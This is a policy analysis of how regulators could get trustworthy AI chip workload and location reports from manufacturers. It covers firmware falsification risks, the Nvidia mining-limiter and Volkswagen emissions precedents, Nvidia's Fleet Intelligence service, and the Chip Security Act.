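Hidden non-compliance is the hardest kind to deal with because it looks the same to the regulator as full compliance. The monitor sends false readings for some customers or in some conditions. The manufacturer has signed the firmware, so the chip's fingerprint matches the reference value and the signature on each report is valid. Attestation misses this because it was designed to catch an operator who changes the firmware, and here the firmware is unchanged.

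A manufacturer might have reasons to falsify the reports. The developers that a mandate targets are among the manufacturer's largest customers, and a chip that under-reported their work would appeal to them. The manufacturer's own government might also order it to send false reports to a foreign regulator.

Crude falsification would be easy to discover. If the firmware understated the power of 100,000 H100s by 40%, the chips would report 42 megawatts while drawing 70, and the building's electricity meter would show the gap. A careful manufacturer would leave the power readings alone and falsify the tensor core counter, which could report the much lower activity typical of generating text while the chip was training. The meter would not reveal this, since inference can draw as much power as training.

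Even unintentional sensor errors could help hide an undeclared run. If the sensors on all 100,000 chips read 5% too high, they would overstate total power by 3.5 megawatts. That is more than twice the full power draw of 2,000 H100s, enough chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

### Nvidia's cryptocurrency-mining limiter

In 2021 Nvidia built a workload detector into its own products for commercial reasons. Cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards meant for gamers. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Nvidia announced that the driver for a new card, the RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and roughly halve its speed. It also launched a separate line of cards for miners. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*, Nvidia said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's start-up code protected the limit.

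Less than a month after the RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia itself released a driver for developers and early testers that still contained internal code that removed the mining limit in some configurations. The cards accepted the driver because it was a genuine Nvidia release with a valid signature (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). Nvidia withdrew the download, but people already had copies, and the driver had no expiry date. A few other checks still worked, such as one for the slow connections to the host that are common in mining machines.

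In April Nvidia released a corrected driver and made it the minimum version for RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, thought Nvidia had probably blown tiny fuses in the new chips so that they would reject older start-up code. Cards already sold could still use the faulty driver, and the new cards carried the same label.

Nvidia removed the limiter in 2022, after Ethereum stopped using mining. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs* reported that new drivers for Windows and Linux no longer applied it. In a test for PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, an RTX 3080 Ti mining a similar currency sped up from 75 to 103 million attempts per second.

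The Ethereum mining limiter is evidence that a manufacturer can detect a workload on chips it has sold, at least in an easy case. The case was easy because Ethereum miners all ran the same published algorithm, whereas AI developers train models in many ways and often change their methods.

The faulty driver also shows that a mandate would need a way to retire bad releases on chips already in use, because firmware issued by mistake still carries the manufacturer's signature. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a chip could stop working unless it installs an update every three months or so. Such a rule would have limited how long the faulty driver remained usable, but a manufacturer could then shut down data centres around the world by failing to issue an update.

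Nvidia kept its limiter only while it had a commercial reason to. Customers would probably dislike a reporting monitor, so a manufacturer would have a commercial reason to remove it.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen used its diesel engine firmware to deceive regulators. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software detected official emissions tests from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the emissions controls in full during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Regulators approved the cars from the 2009 to the 2015 model years because the official tests took place in laboratories.

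In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported that two Volkswagens emitted far more than the limit when driven on ordinary roads with portable equipment measuring their exhaust. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars that December for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars in 2015 and found their emissions still too high. Volkswagen admitted using software to cheat on emissions tests only after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had that software.

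Chip firmware could recognise a test more easily than car software can. Each chip has its own identity, so the firmware could report accurately on the chips a regulator had bought and falsify reports from chips on a list. Laboratory tests would not find this. The regulator would have to pick chips at random in working data centres, connect its own meters and run jobs that looked like customers' work.

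The number of chips a regulator would have to test depends on how widespread the cheating was. Volkswagen installed its software in every car of the affected models, so two cars were enough to raise suspicion. If a manufacturer falsified reports from only 0.5% of its chips, a test of 100 random chips would have a 39% chance of including at least one of them, and a test of 1,000 chips would have a 99% chance. The tests would also have to recognise a false report, which is harder for chips than for cars. Researchers could measure exactly what came out of a Volkswagen's exhaust pipe, but a regulator would have to infer a chip's operations from outside measurements, such as those of supply current in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*.

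### Ways to rely less on the manufacturer's word

Under code escrow, the manufacturer would deposit its firmware source code with an independent party, which would release the code to the regulator in agreed circumstances, such as the manufacturer's bankruptcy or refusal to maintain the monitor. Escrow is common in commercial software contracts and fairly cheap. But the deposit would have to include the compilers, build instructions and hardware documentation for every release, and someone would have to check that it was complete. Even then, the regulator could not install anything without the signing key. The manufacturer could deposit the key too, but anyone who stole it could sign firmware for millions of chips. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) describes secure boot designs that keep the matching public key in read-only memory, where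 nobody could replace it after a theft.

An independent audit would let outsiders read the code before chips run it. Ruiloba Portilla compares three approaches. An outside auditor who inspects the code and signs its fingerprint gives the most assurance but is slow. Several reviewers inside the company can sign it instead, which keeps the code private but requires trust in the company. Dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in its emissions fraud, which is a reason for caution about internal review. A trusted program, possibly an AI agent, could also review the code in a protected area of a processor and publish only its verdict. This would be faster but would depend on how well the program reviews code.

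Delay is the main drawback of outside audits. If a manufacturer released firmware every month and each audit took three months, data centres would have to choose between running unaudited code and waiting for security fixes. Auditors could work faster if the manufacturer kept the monitor small and separate from the rest of the firmware, but they would still have to check that other code on the chip couldn't alter the monitor's inputs.

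An audit of source code also proves little if the chip runs different code. With reproducible builds, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. The auditor could compile the approved code and compare the resulting file's fingerprint with the one in a chip's attestation report. The manufacturer would have to remove anything that varies between builds, such as time stamps, and share its tools with the auditor. An H100's report contains 64 measurements, so Nvidia would also have to document which ones covered the monitor. A compromised compiler could still insert hidden code, so the parties would have to examine the build tools too.

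The regulator could also hold a second signing key. A chip would then run firmware F only if both of these checks passed:

Verify(K_M, H(F), σ_M) and Verify(K_R, H(F), σ_R)

K_M and K_R are the public keys of the manufacturer and the regulator, σ_M and σ_R are their signatures, and H(F) is the fingerprint of the firmware. Requiring both signatures would prevent the manufacturer from issuing a new release alone, either by mistake or on purpose. This would have blocked Nvidia's faulty mining driver if the regulator had tested the driver before signing it. A regulator that signed whatever it received would only add delay, so a second signature is much more useful when combined with audits and reproducible builds.

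Several governments could share this role. The flexHEG designers suggest that a group of states could jointly control a chip's rules. Suppose three states hold keys and each has an independent 5% chance of withholding its signature from a given update. If all three must sign, they will block about 14% of updates. If two signatures are enough, they will block only about 0.7%, but two states could then overrule the third.

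If firmware needed a second signature from the regulator, foreign buyers might not want chips that depend on another government's approval, and a delay in signing could leave a known security flaw open. The regulator could avoid both problems by keeping its own list of approved firmware fingerprints and rejecting reports from chips that run anything else. This would work with existing attestation and would not stop any chip from running, but it could only reveal the use of unapproved firmware, not prevent it.

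Open designs would reduce the amount of secret code. Ansari notes that the flexHEG designers recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra for the guarantee processor. Both are published designs for the small security block that checks a chip's firmware and identity, and Nvidia helped to develop Caliptra. Governments that distrust each other could inspect the same published design. Adoption would take time because the block has to go into new chips, and the rest of the chip, including the counters, would still be closed.

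Publishing the monitor would help people evade it. Rahman and Tajdari found that an evader who could study their classifier's inner workings defeated it up to 94% of the time, until they retrained it on the evader's disguises. A regulator could publish the code that reads and signs the counters but keep the classifier on its own servers. The servers would then need the detailed readings, which reveal more about customers' businesses.

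### Dependencies that would remain

None of these measures would let a regulator produce working firmware for a chip whose manufacturer has stopped cooperating. A second signature gives the regulator a veto, and escrow gives it the code, but it can't install that code without the manufacturer's signature. The manufacturer could remove this dependency for one generation of chips by agreeing in advance to let them run a regulator's monitor in a restricted part of the firmware. It would have to agree again for the next generation.

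The regulator would also have to trust the chip hardware. On Hopper and Blackwell chips, the security processor starts from code fixed in the chip and finishes its own checks before the driver loads. An audit of later firmware can't rule out a flaw in that code or in the counters' circuits. Inspectors could take apart a sample of chips and compare them with the published design, but this would destroy the chips and would not show whether the manufacturer had kept copies of the identity keys. The flexHEG designers conclude that all parties would have to monitor, to their own satisfaction, the supply chain for the guarantee processors and enclosures.

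The manufacturer is also the only party that could fix security flaws, and it would have to do so for as long as the chips are in use. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* cites researchers who broke Nvidia's confidential computing at low cost. If the manufacturer issued no fix for a flaw, the regulator would have to either accept reports it could not trust or reject them and go without reports from every affected data centre.

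A mandate that used confidential computing to document workloads would also depend on other companies. Nvidia's version works only with protected virtual machines on the host's main processor, such as those that Intel and AMD support. Gu and colleagues list twelve published studies of security flaws in those systems, and Nvidia can't fix the flaws.

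## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a reporting service run by a manufacturer

Nvidia already does part of what a reporting mandate would require. Its Fleet Intelligence service collects readings from chips in customers' data centres, stores them on Nvidia's servers and checks the identity of newer chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use it. Nvidia offers the records as evidence of where chips are, not of what they are computing.

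### The agent on the host

The service depends on an agent, a small program that the customer installs on each server like any other Linux software. The agent is open source, so customers can check what it sends. According to Nvidia's *Architecture* page, a reading passes from the chip to the driver, NVML, Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), and then the agent. All of this software runs on machines that the operator controls.

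The agent collects more than the nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari used. Nvidia's *Configuration* page lists components for power, temperature, clock speed, memory, utilisation and traffic to the host. It also lists components for profiling, NVLink and InfiniBand, a network that connects the servers in many AI clusters. DCGM's profiling counters include tensor-core activity, though the page doesn't specify which counters the agent sends. Nvidia's example of how to switch off a component uses the profiling one.

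By default the agent takes and sends readings once a minute and updates its inventory of the machine once an hour. The operator can change these intervals in a settings file. Other settings leave out the readings or turn off attestation. Nvidia's *Usage* page describes a single command that deletes the machine's credentials, after which the agent sends Nvidia nothing until someone enrols it again. These features are sensible in a tool that customers choose to install, but under a mandate operators could use them to avoid reporting.

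Even on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, attestation works only when the machine is not in confidential computing mode, according to Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide. Since version 1.4 of the service, the agent has also run on A100s, which are older than H100s, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes. The service has no signed evidence of identity for A100s or H100s. Their serial numbers reach Nvidia through the host's software, so an operator who altered that software could make a missing H100 appear to be present.

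The release notes also mention an "out-of-band" collector, which usually means one that takes readings through a server's separate management processor instead of its operating system. A tenant who rents a whole server often controls the operating system and could stop the ordinary agent, but normally can't reach the management processor, although the operator can.

The agent sends its data to an address on Nvidia's domain, and Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* page confirms that Nvidia hosts the service. Customers see the results on a dashboard, and the service keeps them for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. This seems to conflict with a TechCrunch report, quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, that the tool "does not provide data directly to Nvidia".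 Both can be true if Nvidia stores the records on customers' behalf without using them to look for smuggled chips. Nvidia does say it will use some of the data itself, gathering anonymous fault signals from all the machines to predict failures.

When Nvidia first announced the service, it said that the software could not change a chip's configuration or operation, and that Nvidia chips contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Chinese regulators had already questioned the company about backdoors. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Nvidia therefore could not switch off smuggled chips, even if the service showed that they were in China.

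### How a location check works

A location check measures how long a chip takes to return a signed reply to a server's challenge. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, then at 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre the distance d between them, in kilometres, can be at most:

d = 200 × t / 2 = 100 × t

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres, which is consistent with a data centre in southern Malaysia. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply in under 20 milliseconds would rule out Hainan and everywhere further north in China.

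The real distance is usually well below the limit because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. If signing takes 2 milliseconds and the server doesn't allow for it, the limit grows by 200 kilometres. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply removes most of the delay from network traffic. Using several servers narrows the area further, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

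An operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than light allows, so a chip in Shanghai can appear further from Singapore than it is, but never closer. Relaying the challenge through a computer in Malaysia doesn't help, because the key that signs the reply is inside the chip in Shanghai. The smuggler would have to extract the key and use a copy near the server. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) quotes Petrie as saying that Nvidia's key is very small and difficult to remove. It also notes that deliberately slow replies would make the range of possible locations suspiciously large, perhaps the whole globe.

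The precision of this method depends on the number of servers and their distance from the chip. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 servers would give good accuracy worldwide, enough to tell whether a chip was still in the country it was exported to. Telling Malaysia from China is easy, but the task is much harder near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds, including the time taken to sign it, to show that a chip was on the Vietnamese side.

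Nvidia's location feature appears to aim for roughly country-level detail. In December 2025 TRT World reported that the company had privately demonstrated a feature that estimated a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, using the chip's confidential computing functions. Nvidia told Wccftech that the technology helps to indicate the country where a chip is operating, and PC Guide described its accuracy as similar to looking up an internet address. The records in the released service look more precise. Nvidia's *Get inventory report* page lists a city, a country, and a latitude and longitude, and its example gives the coordinates to four decimal places, or about 11 metres, which is more precise than any delay measurement over an ordinary network could justify.

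The reliability of the coordinates also depends on whether they come from delay measurements or from the machine's public internet address, which is in the same record. An operator could route a Shanghai server's traffic through a computer in Kuala Lumpur. The agent has a setting for this kind of relay, which many companies use for ordinary network security. An address lookup would then place the server in Malaysia, but a delay measurement would not give this false location. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) noted that Nvidia had not explained how it would verify locations for audits.

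### From optional tool to requirement

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an opt-in service for data-centre operators who wanted to find faults and save energy. It made the service generally available for free in May 2026. Early users included the cloud companies Lambda and IREN.

Pressure to use Fleet Intelligence grew in November. Early that month, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, in Tom's Hardware, relayed a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the service. The next day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions in Congress about how the company's chips had reached China.

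Suspected diversion of its chips to China explains why Nvidia chose neoclouds. US officials are investigating Megaspeed, a neocloud in Singapore, over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the server maker Gigabyte shipped Blackwell servers to a customer in Malaysia before they reportedly turned up in Shanghai.

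It is not entirely clear which companies the requirement covers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes it as covering non-US neocloud providers, while CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* refers to "some" overseas providers. Either way, it leaves out American cloud companies and AI developers that run their own data centres, which include most of the companies likely to do the largest training runs.

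Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about 2.5% of its estimated 2023 shipments. The requirement should raise the number, but Nvidia has given no start date, TecnoAndroid reports.

According to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026), customers use Fleet Intelligence to prove the identity and location of their chips, and the records feed into audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The department does not appear to receive a live feed. Customers can download an inventory report signed by Nvidia. The signature lets an auditor check that nobody edited the report afterwards, but not that the host sent accurate data. The report lists serial numbers, locations, firmware versions and attestation results, but no power or utilisation readings.

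Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, which matters because a smuggler won't install the agent on a stolen server. The service can show that an enrolled chip has moved or stopped reporting, but finding chips that were never enrolled requires comparing enrollments with sales records. Nvidia can do this because it knows which chips it sold and to whom, although chips often pass through server makers and resellers before reaching the customer.

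TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that Nvidia has also disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty for companies that refuse. Nvidia can't turn off their chips, but it could withhold partner status, support or future sales. That is a much stronger threat to a neocloud that needs each new generation of chips than to a company that has all the chips it wants.

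A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. He also worried that the new export rules would burden honest customers across the region.

World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* reports, citing CNBC, that Nvidia also wants neoclouds to give assurances that restricted companies will not use the neoclouds' chips remotely. Fleet Intelligence can't verify those assurances because it does not record who a neocloud's customers are.

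### What a regulator would need for workloads

| | Fleet Intelligence | Workload reporting mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Where the monitor runs | On the host, mostly | In the chip's firmware |
| What the chip signs | Evidence of its identity and firmware, on Blackwell and later | Every reading |
| Who imposes it | Nvidia, on some of its customers | A government, by law |
| What it verifies | Identity and location | The kind and amount of computing |
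| Who receives the data | Nvidia's cloud service, then auditors through the customer | The regulator or its agent |
| Which chips must report | Those of neoclouds outside the United States | All AI chips sold or exported |

The readings would need the least work to be useful to a regulator. Fleet Intelligence already collects most of what Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses, but once a minute instead of once a second. At that rate, a 30-second window would contain at most one reading, and the pattern of pre-training steps would not be visible. The slower cycle of reinforcement learning might still be, with perhaps 8 to 15 readings per step. The operator can already set the agent to take readings every second, so a regulator could require that setting.

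Grouping chips by training run would take more work. The service sorts machines into "node groups" and "compute zones", but the operator supplies these labels, which describe machine types and locations rather than jobs. A developer could train one model across several groups without the records showing it. The NVLink and InfiniBand data might help show which machines were exchanging results, but the regulator would need to know how the operator had wired the network.

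The service would also need to handle gaps in its records more strictly. By default, each transmission covers only the last minute, the agent retries a failed one up to three times, and the host keeps its own copy for 24 hours. A two-day network failure would therefore leave a permanent gap in the record. The service does show which machines are offline, and it can remove them from the customer's inventory after a set period, though the removal date stays in the inventory reports. A regulator would want the host to keep every report until the service confirmed receipt, and direct notice when a machine stopped reporting.

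None of these changes would stop a dishonest operator from altering the readings on the host, so Nvidia would still have to move the monitor into the chip's firmware. Nvidia already has the service, the certificates and the attestation software, so it would start well ahead of a regulator building a system from nothing. But chips older than Blackwell might need a different solution. These include the H100s in use today, which could complete a very large training run on their own.

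Until then, the existing records could help check operators who have no strong reason to cheat. A year of power and utilisation data for each enrolled chip is enough to test whether a declared training run happened roughly when and where the developer said it did. A regulator could ask customers to download the data from the service and share it, or seek a legal order requiring Nvidia to hand it over. Operators could respond by turning the readings off. Press accounts of the November requirement mention only identity and location, so a neocloud might be able to comply while sending no workload data.

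A law would also have to specify who runs the service. If Nvidia ran it, the company would be monitoring its own customers and holding data they may regard as trade secrets. Nvidia can also change the terms of its requirement at any time, and the requirement has no effect on chips made by AMD or Huawei. A regulator could have the data sent to its own servers instead. The agent is open source and can already export readings in a standard format to other systems, so this would be one of the easier changes.

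## How governments can obtain the manufacturer's cooperation

To receive workload reports for years, a government would need enough legal authority over the manufacturer to make it write, sign and maintain a monitor, even if its customers objected. The government could not rely on a company policy like Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement.

### What the law can compel

| Legal tool | What it can require of a manufacturer | Main limit |
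|---|---|---|
| Statute | Build, sign and maintain a monitor; report truthfully | Works only on companies that the state can punish or that need its market |
| Export licence conditions | Add a monitor to chips before they leave the country | No effect on chips sold at home |
| Procurement | Supply reporting chips to government agencies and their contractors | The government has to buy enough chips to matter |
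| Liability | Pay for harm, which may encourage precautions | Does not specify any firmware |
| Court order | Help with a particular investigation | Courts have not settled whether this includes writing or signing new firmware |

Governments can compel the most cooperation by passing a statute. The US Congress set a precedent with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, which requires telephone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps and requires the makers of their switching equipment to supply the necessary features promptly and at a reasonable price. A workload reporting law could put similar duties on chip manufacturers. It would also have to make them sign firmware updates for as long as the chips are in use, and penalise false readings.

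The United States is well placed to enforce such a law because Nvidia and AMD are American companies. Most other governments could only make reporting a condition of selling in their market. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, for example, companies anywhere will have to supply security updates, generally for at least five years, to sell connected products in the EU. Countries with smaller markets have less leverage. In early 2025 the British government reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to customers' encrypted cloud backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users instead of building a way in. A chip manufacturer that disliked a national reporting law could stop selling its newest chips in that country.

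Conditions on export licences meet less legal resistance. Exporters of advanced AI chips already need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which doesn't have to grant one. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, does not count new licence requirements as mandates on companies, because the law contains no presumption that BIS will approve an export (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). But licence conditions apply only to exported chips, and American developers train many of the largest models at home. The conditions also lose force after delivery, when the manufacturer's main reason to keep a monitor working is that it wants the next licence.

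Governments can also use their purchasing power. US federal agencies have to protect sensitive data with cryptographic products that have passed tests under a standard called FIPS 140, so companies that want to sell to those agencies submit their products for testing. An agency could likewise buy only chips that report their workloads, or rent computing only from cloud companies that use such chips. However, private companies buy most AI chips, and a manufacturer could write a separate firmware version for government customers and leave everyone else's chips unchanged.

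Liability is a more indirect tool. A manufacturer might add a monitor if courts could hold it responsible for harm from a model that someone trained illegally on its chips. But a victim would have to trace the harm to the model, the model to the training run, and the run to some failing by the manufacturer. Liability seems more useful as a penalty for false reports, especially alongside rewards for employees who expose them. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes a separate Senate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would give informants 10 to 30% of the fines the government collects for export violations.

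### Apple and the FBI

The best-known attempt to make a manufacturer sign firmware began after a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used for work but could not unlock it, because the phone slowed down repeated passcode guesses and might have been set to erase its data after ten wrong ones. On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to supply a version of the phone's software without these protections.

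The FBI needed Apple mainly because the phone would run only software that carried Apple's signature, even if the FBI's own programmers could write that software. A regulator that wanted to install a monitor on an H100 would need Nvidia for the same reason.

The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. In 1977 the Supreme Court used the act to make the New York Telephone Company help the FBI record the numbers dialled from a suspect's phone. In such cases, courts consider how closely the company is connected to the case, how heavily the order would burden it and whether the government needs its help.

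Apple argued that its burden was much heavier than the telephone company's. It would have to create software it considered dangerous, and it estimated that this would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks. It also argued that Congress had chosen not to impose such a duty on companies like Apple, and that forcing it to write and sign code would violate its right to free speech. The government replied that the work was modest for a company of Apple's size and that the software would run on only one phone.

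No court resolved the argument. The day before a 22 March hearing, the government asked to postpone it because someone outside the government had shown it another way into the phone. A week later it said it had the data and no longer needed Apple. In a separate drug case in Brooklyn, another magistrate judge had ruled in February that the All Writs Act did not authorise a similar order. The government appealed but dropped the case in April after someone supplied the passcode. Magistrate judges' rulings do not bind other courts, so the law on this point is still unsettled.

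Even if the FBI had won, the ruling would have been of little use to a regulator. The All Writs Act lets courts issue orders only in support of an existing case, so a court might at most order Nvidia to help investigate a particular cluster. Requiring a monitor on every chip would take legislation. A statute would remove the doubt about the courts' authority, but a manufacturer could still argue that the requirement was compelled speech.

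### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, the main US bill on verifying exported AI chips, would work through export controls. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 8 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The newest public version is Representative Bill Huizenga's proposed amendment to the House defence bill, dated 28 June 2026 (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

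| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Location verification on every exported chip | Any approved way to verify that a chip has not gone to a prohibited destination |
| Deadline | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Duty to notify | Licence holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | Commerce may require reports when a check fails or someone tampers with a chip |
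| Workloads | Commerce must study "workload verification methods" | No mention |
| Disabling chips | Commerce must study ways to modify the functions of smuggled chips | Commerce has no duty to require a kill switch |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional |

The June version allows software, firmware, hardware and physical mechanisms. It lists regular audits at the customer's site, regular statements from a US-based or otherwise reliable company that it still controls its chips, and location checks using a landmark server. Commerce may accept other methods that provide significant confidence, and may set different requirements by region and company.

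Audits and location checks require very different amounts of help from the manufacturer. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia imports 10,000 Blackwell chips. If Commerce accepts audits, someone visits the building and counts the chips, and Nvidia doesn't have to change any firmware. If Commerce requires location checks, Nvidia has to make sure the chips can answer the landmark server. Neither method would reveal whether the chips were training a model, because the legal test is only whether a chip has been illegally diverted.

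Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice, so a smuggler could prepare for them. Video inspections are cheaper, but the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warns in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that an operator could stage them or use AI to fake the footage. IAPS suggests using location checks first and inspecting when something looks wrong, though location checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

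If the June version became law on 20 December 2026, Commerce would have to report its recommended mechanisms to Congress by mid-July 2027, propose regulations by mid-September and issue a final rule by December 2027. It would assess possible improvements by December 2028 and could then take two more years to require them.

The duty to notify has weakened over time. The original bill required licence holders to report credible information promptly. The committee version of March 2026, which Rehman quotes, required the final rule to include a reporting duty. The June version changed "includes" to "may include", so Commerce could leave the duty out. It would also let Commerce keep a record of where each chip is and who uses it, and require anyone who designs or sells exported chips to provide information for the record. This could give officials useful documentation from Nvidia, but it does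 not require Nvidia to sign anything.

The June version of the Chip Security Act would not order kill switches or similar features, but it does not prohibit them. Under that version, nothing in the section may be construed to direct Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area). Another provision preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, makes the broader claim that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches and backdoors.

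Similarly, the act cannot be read as an order to require hardware changes for location checks or to apply any of its requirements to chips in the United States. Commerce could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, among other conditions.

CBO expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten full-time employees to carry out the act, at an average cost of $240,000 a year each. Ten people could review evidence from exporters but could not inspect data centres around the world. Companies would therefore have to produce most of the evidence, and a workload mandate modelled on the act would depend heavily on the manufacturer's figures.

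The act could still lead to workload reporting. The later assessments must consider methods of preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, and Commerce could decide that workload verification is one of them. It would need to justify this as an export control measure, and it could not use the act to monitor American data centres.

### From introduction to the defence bill

Huizenga introduced the House version a week after Cotton's bill. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for exploring location verification, but industry groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a review of technical feasibility before any legislation, according to Transformer. A July draft on the House Rules Committee website already accepted audits and company certifications as well as location checks. In August, Huizenga's draft amendment to that year's defence bill extended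 the deadline to one year (House Rules Committee, 2025). The act did not become law in 2025.

Smuggling cases sustained support for the bill. On 20 March 2026, its lead sponsors wrote to the Commerce Department, asking it to start on some of the bill's provisions without waiting for Congress. Sen. Tom Cotton's office (2026) published the letter. At about the same time, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). Huizenga said the bill had benefited from industry feedback and the administration's technical help (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

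Sponsors then tried again to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress reliably passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Sen. Jim Banks's office, reported that the Senate's version would probably include it. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

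Then the Megaspeed affair made Nvidia's handling of export controls a national scandal. On 29 October, the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered Alice Huang, who was close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a Chinese intelligence asset (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). She had been an executive at Megaspeed, the Singapore neocloud under investigation over diverted chips. Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, acknowledged an affair, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later after President Trump lobbied the board.

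El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) cites a Reuters report alleging that Alice Huang facilitated at least $7.5 billion in shipments of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. Investigations continue, and Megaspeed has said it complies with export laws and will cooperate with American authorities.

Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies can be trusted with such sensitive technology without "perpetual oversight", and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting profits before national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Eastland reported the next day that, shortly before the hearing, Scott had become the last leading lawmaker to agree to include the Chip Security Act in the final defence bill.

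As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text and Congress had not voted on it. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the bill had changed little. It had also come through the reconciliation of the House and Senate versions, when the administration typically lobbies for final changes. Until the text is public, it is unclear whether the reporting duty is still optional, as it was in the June version.

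### Industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents US chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in early March. SIA (2026) said it could not support mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms on chips. It warned that rushing complex and costly features into law would undermine trust in American semiconductors.

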